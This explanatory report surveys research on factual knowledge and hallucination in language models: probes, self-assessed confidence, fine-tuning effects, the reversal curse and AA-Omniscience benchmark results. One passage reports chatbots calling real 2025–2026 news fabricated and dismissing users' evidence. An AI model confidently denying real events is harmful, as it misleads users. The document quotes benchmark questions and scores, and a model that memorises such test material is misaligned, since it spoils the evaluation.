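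A model that lacks a fact has to consult a source or decline to answer, but a model that has stored the fact might only need a better prompt. To test this, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt asking for factual and precise answers "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors models made when they had stored the fact, depending on the model and setting, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors they made when they hadn't.

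The comparison somewhat favours prompting because the researchers selected the known questions for having been answered correctly under another prompt, so almost any change of wording might restore some right answers. The corrective prompt is also nearly the same as the one that preceded the errors in the mildest setting. It may work by changing answers that are sensitive to wording rather than by making the model check its memory.

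Hidden states contain some information about which remedy a question needs. A classifier had to distinguish between correct answers, errors of ignorance and errors despite knowledge. It was right about 50% of the time in most settings and 60% to 70% of the time after the wrong examples, compared with 33% by chance.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

Six failed attempts don't prove that a model lacks a fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from each of three models. The questions were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. If the true answer wasn't among the samples, the researchers added it to the candidates.

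They paired right candidate answers to a question with wrong ones, and defined the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. This is close to an AUROC for a single question. They then compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a probe applied to its hidden state after it has processed the question and a candidate answer.

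One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which apparently misled Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
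| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Across the three models, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

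Luck could explain some of these cases. With only four wrong candidates, random scoring would rank a single right answer first one time in five. But nothing in the probe's training would bias it toward answers the model never writes, because its positive examples were the model's own top answers and its negative examples came from more random sampling.

This hidden knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates, but ensuring that requires already knowing the answer.

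### Reading an answer and selecting it

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied how an answer can be present in the middle of a network without appearing in the output. They asked eight models, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 PopQA questions each. For each failure, they looked at the first token of the right answer.

One of their methods, the logit lens, applies the model's output step to a middle layer, as if the network ended there. They called the right token readable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. The right token was readable in 23% to 42% of the failures. Two other methods gave 33% to 43% and 27% to 31%, while a control trained on randomised labels gave 10% to 15%.

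Whether the model writes the token depends on the scores at the last layer, called logits, which the model converts into probabilities:

selection margin = score of the right token − score of its strongest rival

Suppose "Lyon" is the right answer and scores 14.0, while "Paris" scores 14.8. The margin is −0.8, so the model starts its answer with "Paris" even if "Lyon" was readable earlier.

Each token's score is the sum of its average over all the test questions and a part specific to the current question. In 67% to 82% of failures, the wrong token had a higher average than the right one. Averages also tended to be higher for frequent tokens, with correlations of about 0.50 to 0.57. But when Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction in the final state most closely linked to frequency, the right token came first in only 2% to 5% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2% after a random change of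 the same size. Token frequency is therefore only a small part of what keeps the right answer from ranking first.

Next, they raised the final state's support for the right token to the level typical of the model's correct answers. The right token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30% to 38%. A first token is often just the start of a name. If the edit restores "George" when the answer is George Eliot, the model may still continue with "Orwell".

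The edit requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't be used to correct errors. Its success is also weak evidence that the model knew the answer, because it fixed unreadable failures at least as often as readable ones with similar margins. The edit might add enough support to make almost any token win.

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The earlier version applied a normalisation step twice at the last layer, which distorted its results. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn the earlier claim that the models fall into two groups with different causes of failure.

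Their comparison of prompt formats is better evidence of stored facts. For each model, they found 18 to 45 questions that it answered correctly in one format but not in another, such as "Q:" and "A:" instead of "Question:" and "Answer:". They copied the hidden state entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failed one. This restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. The samples are small, but the effect is large and suggests that formatting can affect how strongly a stored fact influences the output.

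### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also answer a question about a fact correctly but fail when the question is reversed. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Tom Cruise as her son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the right parent 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent it had named, it was right only 33% of the time.

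In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then couldn't answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they were no more likely to output the right name than a random word. The same models can reverse a statement if it appears in the prompt, so they do capture the relation.

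The likely cause is that a model learns to predict text from left to right. A sentence that puts Tom Cruise before his mother trains the model to produce her name after his, but not his after hers. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in controlled experiments that training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed adding the second order by also training on reversed text with the names kept intact. They argue that more web text alone won't solve the problem, because word frequencies are so uneven that many facts remain rare.

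The gap is much smaller in recent models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that GPT-5, with reasoning switched off, recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed that order. Reasoning cut the gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models tested, so the models could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce.

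This doesn't show that newer models can learn a fact backwards from text that states it only forwards. Facts on Wikipedia may also appear elsewhere in the opposite order, but Berglund and colleagues' invented facts appeared in only one order. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on forward statements alone doesn't teach the model the reverse.

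The familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found could also fail on reversed questions. Mary Lee Pfeiffer is far less famous than her son, so a model might classify her as unknown and decline to answer, even though it has stored the connection between them.

### What does "known" mean?

How many facts a model "knows" depends heavily on the test. Ruscio and Thompson's three readers gave broadly similar totals but often picked different questions, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures.

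*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in response to at least one of two prompts that quote the Wikipedia text leading up to it. It counts the fact as known only if the model correctly answers four differently worded questions, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Part of this gap arises because the test for knowing a fact is stricter than the test for encoding it.

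Another count uses what models claim to know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on US financial facts tied to specific dates, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one task, the model only had to pick the right value. In another, every value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess.

GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the 1,340 facts used to measure accuracy, but said it knew only 38% of the full set of 2,226. The smaller set excludes figures a model could get right by repeating the previous month's. Among the facts GPT-5 said it didn't know, it picked the right value 61% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance. For instance, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, but chose the correct figure of $55.51.

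A rough memory may be enough to choose the right option, because neighbouring options differ by about one typical monthly change. If so, the model is right to say that it doesn't know the exact price, but its answer isn't a blind guess. Among facts GPT-5 said it didn't know, its accuracy was 75% for those from the period it had learned about and 33% for later ones. Most of its success therefore seems to come from memory, not from following trends.

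These counts matter for different purposes. A probe that finds "Volvo Buses" may help a researcher, but a user who asks Gemma the question gets "BMW", so the fact is unavailable to that user. A developer deciding whether to retrain the model or change the prompt would want to know that the model contains the fact.

### True events that a model calls false

Models can also mistake a real event for an invention when it happened after their training data ends. The data contains nothing about the event, so the model should answer that it can't tell whether it happened, but sometimes it answers that it didn't.

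In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release and forgot to turn on its search tool. According to the news site Storyboard18, the model insisted that the year was 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles and screenshots from 2025, it called them fabricated and pointed to supposed signs of AI manipulation.

ChatGPT made a similar mistake on 3 January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When *Wired* asked about it, ChatGPT replied that Maduro had not been captured, and Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that such reports came from misinformation. Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

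Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, even though its model's training data ended in September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, therefore attributes the earlier error to the system that decides when to search. That decision also depends on recognising that the model's memory may be out of date.

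A wrong assumption about the date probably contributes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that, after fine-tuning, models behave as if the current year were within a year of their training cutoff. Existing methods can change the year a model states, but they have less effect on the year implied by its other predictions. If a model assumes it is 2024, a news report from 2025 appears to describe the future, so calling the report fake can seem reasonable.

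Low plausibility can have the same effect even when the event isn't recent. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026), a model labelled a video of a real construction accident fake because it judged the injury "highly improbable". It also treated 29 February 2024 as a nonexistent date, although the leap-year rule is enough to show that the date existed.

Even the date when a model's knowledge ends is hard to determine. Qian and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on financial facts dated after mid-2021, but its answers still indicated that it knew many of those dated up to early 2023. Its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023.

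Training can greatly affect how models respond beyond that point. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), models declined between 13% (Gemma 3 4B) and 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of questions about later events. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave models claims about news from November 2025, evidence dated at least three days before each event, and the option to answer "ambiguous". The more capable models often chose it when the evidence couldn't settle a claim. But "ambiguous" was the correct label for 84% of the claims at that stage, so a model that always chose it would have scored well too.

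## Can a model be trained to judge whether its answer is right?

The most direct way to check a model's answer is to ask the model whether the answer is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tried this with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. A model answered a question, then read its answer followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it gave to "(A)", called P(True), was used as its confidence in the answer.

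Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for most answers. Calibration improved when the prompt contained 20 examples. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers tend to lie close to the boundary of what it accepts as true, or that it is overconfident about them.

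The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before they had proposed an answer. They called this P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, the model gave 30 answers. If 20 of them were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". These are the AUROC values for the largest model:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
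|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but only weakly to the other tasks. Calibration was often poor on new tasks, even when the model ranked the questions well.

P(IK) seems to reflect at least some knowledge of the particular model, and not only how hard a question is for any model. In a comparison of two models with similar ability but different pretraining data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

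The labels also count lucky guesses as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time, so its correct P(IK) is about 0.75 even if it has no idea what a composite number is. Similarly, a model that guesses nationalities from names would get a high P(IK) for people it has never encountered.

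### Measuring how much the answers vary

The method of Farquhar and colleagues, which samples ten answers and groups them by meaning, needs no labelled examples. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model judges. The score, called semantic entropy, measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of group i. The main version of the method calculates the shares from the model's output probabilities. A simpler version just counts the answers in each group and works about as well. For a birthday question, it would give these results:

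| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| The right date every time | 0 |
| The same wrong date every time | 0 |
| One date seven times, another twice, a third once | 0.80 |
| Ten different dates | 2.30 |

The method detects guesses that change from one attempt to the next. It can't tell the first two rows apart, and more samples wouldn't help because the model would keep repeating the same date.

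Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, averaged an AUROC of 0.79. Entropy calculated from the exact wording averaged only 0.69, because it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. P(True) averaged 0.70 in the same tests. But the grouping can cause false alarms. Llama 2 70B correctly dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1 October 1998, but some of its sampled answers said only "1998". The method counted these as a different answer and flagged a confabulation.

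Semantic entropy beat a probe that could, in principle, also detect stable errors, so Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unstable errors made up a large share of the mistakes in the models they tested.

Stable errors were common in a small recent test. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three more sampled answers to the same question. One model repeated its wrong answer in all three samples for four of its nine errors, and the other did so for two of its eight. The confidence that the models stated with their answers predicted correctness better in this test than agreement among samples did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 compared with 0.77 and 0.79.

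That is a much better result for stated confidence than the near-zero correlation in Yax and colleagues' untrained models, but it comes from only 17 errors on trivia questions. Rewording the request without changing its meaning also moved the stated confidence across an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of the same answers.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

For the ten models that Yax and colleagues studied, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the untrained models gave their confidence as a written percentage, while the researchers used a probe to read the trained models' confidence from their hidden states.

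Their multiple-choice questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options each. The models had to choose without written reasoning. The researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gave to the right option. They compared it with consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours any one option:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ ln M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain of one. For a question with four options, the two measures can differ greatly:

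| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The researchers used LoRA and a probe to train each model to predict its accuracy before it answered. They kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of the training data and tested the models on those topics.

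On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency but only 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the level of a blind guess, although its accuracy was often close to zero. Most of the other models behaved similarly on science and medicine.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. This is more likely because the test and training questions were so alike than because sums follow from rules. The test consisted of easy multiplication, and the training data included harder multiplication and easy addition. If the rules were the reason, the confidence of models trained on science or medicine should also have followed accuracy on arithmetic, but it followed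 consistency.

To test this explanation, the researchers measured the distance in meaning between each test question and its 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

The models' confidence began to follow consistency early in training. Later, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the science and medicine questions used for training, but not on new topics. The models had apparently memorised which training questions they got wrong.

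Yax and colleagues compare this second skill to that of an outside observer, who can learn that a model is bad at long multiplication by watching it fail. Consistency, by contrast, is a property of the model's own state, so the model can use it on any question. When they retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network, most of the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic disappeared, but confidence still followed consistency, so the probe wasn't just reading consistency from the finished output.

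Consistency is still a useful guide to accuracy on unfamiliar topics, where the two have a correlation of 0.81. It fails when a model is confident in a wrong answer. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that refusal training hardly worked on associated errors. Yax and colleagues think such errors may be undetectable from the inside, because a model's false beliefs can be as firm as its true ones.

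The study tested only small models, compressed to save memory, on multiple-choice questions. Training also left the models unable to answer questions, so each trained model served as a separate judge of its original version's answers. A larger model that answers in its own words might learn something different.

### What weak discrimination costs

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to isolate the effect of weak discrimination. They generated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, and drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect, so any remaining problem had to come from weak discrimination.

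For 100 questions, the result at an AUROC of 0.71, a loss of 52% of the right answers, looks like this:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Declines doubtful questions | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Even the cautious model gets 5 of its 41 answers wrong, or about one in eight. Yona and colleagues think developers are often unwilling to accept this trade, so their models keep answering and still make things up.

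Yona and colleagues doubt that better training will remove the problem. They cite research in which models learned to report their intentional safety violations but not their hallucinations. A model can report a violation that it represents internally, but not an error that it can't distinguish from knowledge. Some researchers think that better probes might still find a general signal of truth. Yona and colleagues consider that search worthwhile but doubt that such a signal covers rare facts.

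### Hedging instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should answer questions it is unsure about but say how sure it is. They call this faithful uncertainty. A hedged answer can still be useful, since a reader who knows that a date is 60% likely to be right can decide whether to check it.

Their measure compares two numbers for each claim. Intrinsic confidence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. For a response with several claims:

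faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose a model gives 3 July as somebody's birthday, and seven of ten further attempts give other dates. Its intrinsic confidence in 3 July is 0.3. If "She was born on 3 July" sounds 95% certain to a reader, the sentence's faithfulness is 0.35. "It may have been 3 July, but I'm not sure" would score much higher.

The score is averaged evenly over all levels of confidence, and 0.5 means that a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence. Yona and colleagues found that leading models score 0.5 to 0.7, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. They think improvement is achievable because a model only has to match its wording to its own confidence, without knowing whether that confidence is justified.

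The proposal doesn't help with confident errors. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, its intrinsic confidence is 1, and stating the date without a hedge counts as perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this, calling such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can correct. Under their proposal, a wrong answer with a suitable hedge also no longer counts as a hallucination.

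Guessable facts cause another problem. A model that calls Giulia Ferrari Italian in every attempt has high intrinsic confidence, so it could state her nationality without a hedge even though it inferred this from her name. Yona and colleagues say that one number isn't enough and that a model should be able to identify why it is uncertain. But here the model isn't uncertain, so it would need to identify where its answer came from.

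Teaching a model to hedge is also difficult. Yona and colleagues note that post-training tends to make models overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues found that flattening all of a model's output probabilities with one adjustment largely restored its calibration on three tests, but this does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model may also learn to hedge whenever a name looks rare, without using its own uncertainty.

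The training examples also have to match what the model knows. If the target answer is "I don't know" for a fact that the model has stored, the model learns to express doubt about things it knows.

### How fine-tuning can teach a model to invent

The opposite mismatch occurs when training examples confidently state facts that the model doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied its effects in one Google model, PaLM 2-S. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 17 attempts at each of ten different prompts. They fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

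The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When they made up half of the training data, test accuracy peaked at 43.0% early in training, before the model had learned many of them. It fell to 38.8% once the model had learned them all. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula described test accuracy well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model had learned, and U is the corresponding share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact therefore hurt slightly more than learning a known one helped.

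Accuracy also fell on types of questions absent from the training data. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming company founders. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to give answers it had no basis for.

When they replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know", the model declined many of the test questions. These results are from early in training:

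| Training label for unknown facts | Answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 100% | 43% | 57% |
| "I don't know" | 59% | 36% | 22% |

The new labels reduced errors by 35 percentage points and right answers by about 7 points, which is a good tradeoff for most purposes.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues propose that a model can't work out the right answers to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning, but can reduce its penalty by learning what answers to those questions usually look like. It then gives the same kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

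To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across all four letters. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to splitting its probability evenly between B and C.

Trivia questions gave a similar result. When only the unfamiliar training questions had the answer "I don't know", the model declined more often as test questions became less familiar. A model trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen training questions declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often. The model evidently has some signal of how familiar a question is, but training must link "I don't know" to that signal.

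Rewards can also create this link. In one experiment, a model gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. It guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for saying "I don't know", but increasingly declined them when there was no penalty for saying so. In the second case, guessing scores better on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above 60%, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3.

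More recent work suggests that Gekhman and colleagues' result has another cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in three open models. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on facts the model had known well fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones. If the model were only learning to answer without knowledge, training on any unknown fact should cause this drop.

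They therefore varied the names in the new facts. Facts about invented places with realistic names, such as a city called Bergadena in Greece, made the model forget facts about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them. This also suggests the model hadn't run out of memory. The new facts seem to overwrite stored facts about similar things.

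Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points by penalising the model when its outputs differed too much from those of an earlier copy. The model still learned nearly all of the new facts.

They tested facts that the model had known before fine-tuning, while Kang and colleagues were mainly interested in unfamiliar questions, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Fine-tuning on unknown facts can apparently both damage what a model already knows and shape how it responds when it doesn't know the answer.

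### Do models know how much they know about a person?

A model recalling facts about a person has to recognize when it has recalled all the facts it has. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, using invented people who had each written one to eight diary entries. They fine-tuned models on all the entries, one per document, and asked the models to recall everything a particular person had written. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, without errors or additions.

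Small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, so they either left some out or invented extra ones. With enough parameters and training data, models from all three families learned to stop at the right point. They did no worse on people with eight entries than on people with one. Accuracy was much higher when all of a person's entries appeared in a single document, so combining information from separate texts seems to be much of the difficulty.

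The larger models could evidently detect that a fifth entry existed and a sixth didn't, which is a form of noticing that something isn't in memory. But the conditions made this easier than it would be in ordinary use. The entries were numbered, and the training data included complete answers for 90% of the people, so the models had many examples of when to stop. Every person in the test had written at least one entry, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would return nothing for someone who had written none.

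### Can models report their own internal states?

Research on introspection up to December 2026 gives only limited support for trusting what a model says about itself. Comșa and Shanahan argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) that a model's description of how it produced creative writing isn't valid introspection. Controlled tests provide better evidence. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* reports that frontier models have some access to facts about themselves that they couldn't derive from their training data. But the models struggled to predict their own behaviour on long outputs such as stories, and training them to introspect didn't improve their performance on related tasks. In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), some models could use their earlier intentions to distinguish their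 own outputs from text that the researchers had inserted. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes* notes that the researchers couldn't identify the mechanism and allowed that it might be "rather shallow".

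## How well do current models hold back when they do not know?

Outsiders can count how often the leading commercial models guess, even though few can probe these models' hidden states. The most recent counts come from AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test that the company Artificial Analysis runs on new models.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

The original test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system drew the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or removed unsuitable questions. For example, many cases deal with remoteness of damage in contract law, so the system narrowed a question about them to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The answers are short and exact, such as names, dates and numbers.

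The researchers also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the test was hard, so its scores don't show how often a model is wrong on everyday questions.

The models can't search the web. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model sorts the replies into four groups. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

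In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, which removed the questions that had become too easy and those already published, added new ones and revised faulty ones. It has 3,000 questions. The test reports three figures:

accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

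The questions not answered correctly include those the model declined or got partly right. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68% and a hallucination rate of 70%. It did not answer 32% of the questions correctly, and 70% of 32% is about 22%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. Its index is 68 − 22, or 46. Only about a quarter of the answers it gave were false, even though its hallucination rate was 70%.

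### Scores in autumn 2026

These figures are close to those of a real model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The table gives results from version 1.1 and lists each model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before it answers. Most of the October figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). All three sources are by Artificial Analysis. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

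| Model and effort | Month (2026) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | October | 68% | about 70% | about 22% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | October | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October | below about 50% | 4% | 4% or less | 46 or less |
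| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | November | probably 68% or more | 59% | probably 19% or less | probably 49 or more |

Two of the accuracy figures are only limits. Argon wasn't among the three models with the highest index, so its index was at most 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy must have been below about 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy to Claude Fable 5.2, so it probably did at least as well as Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a hallucination rate of 55% at max effort.

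When the test began in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's index of 54 is a large improvement, particularly since version 1.1 of the test dropped the easiest questions and lowered most models' scores.

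General ability is a poor guide to how often a model guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but its hallucination rate is more than five times as high. In 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better AA-Omniscience index than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer model with broader abilities, largely because Llama guessed less.

### What a low rate can hide

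A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that it would have ranked fourth among their 36 models. No real model declined every question, but Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates in 2025, at 26%, with an accuracy of only 16%. It still answered more questions wrongly than correctly, so its index was about −6.

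The three figures together can't show whether a model declined the right questions. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and decline the other 360. Both have an accuracy of 60%, a hallucination rate of 10% and an index of 56. One has stored none of the 360 answers, so every refusal was justified. The other has stored 150 of the answers but withheld them because it couldn't distinguish them from its guesses.

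A tester could distinguish these models by asking the declined questions again and requiring a best guess. The first model should get almost none right except by luck, while the second should get many right. The same test would help explain the difference between Google's two models, Argon and Carbon. Argon gave fewer wrong answers but also at least nine fewer right ones per 100 questions. It may have been able to answer fewer questions, or it may have declined more questions that it could have answered.

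The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 680 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 190 incorrectly, and declines 130. Its hallucination rate is 190 wrong answers out of the 320 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 59%. If it learns to answer 100 of the declined questions correctly, it still gives 190 wrong answers, but now out of 220, so its hallucination rate rises to 86%.

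This affects the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the score, and 100% minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. The points the model earns from the test would therefore fall from about 8.8 to 8.5 after it learned 100 new facts. Its AA-Omniscience index would reflect the change much better, rising from 49 to 59.

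### Did Gemini 4 escape the trade-off?

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues argued that no model combined high coverage with few errors, describing that corner of their chart as "entirely unpopulated". The chart shows results from SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of OpenAI's SimpleQA that Haas and colleagues published in 2025. Most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors. The models that made fewer errors declined far more questions, which meant giving up right answers.

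Gemini 4 Carbon comes closer to that corner than their argument implies. It answered about 59 of every 100 AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 5 wrongly. At the same number of errors, the model in their simulation kept only 36 right answers with an AUROC of 0.71, and would have kept about 54 with an AUROC of 0.85.

Any estimate of how well Carbon separates its right answers from its wrong ones depends on how many questions it would have got right without declining any. If it would have got 68 right and 32 wrong, about the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.1, then by declining it lost about 9 right answers and avoided 27 wrong ones. It kept 86% of the right answers and 14% of the wrong ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of at least about 0.86. If it would have got 75 right, the minimum is about 0.80. These estimates are rough because they treat partly right answers as refusals, but they put Carbon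 near or above 0.85, the top of Yona and colleagues' typical range.

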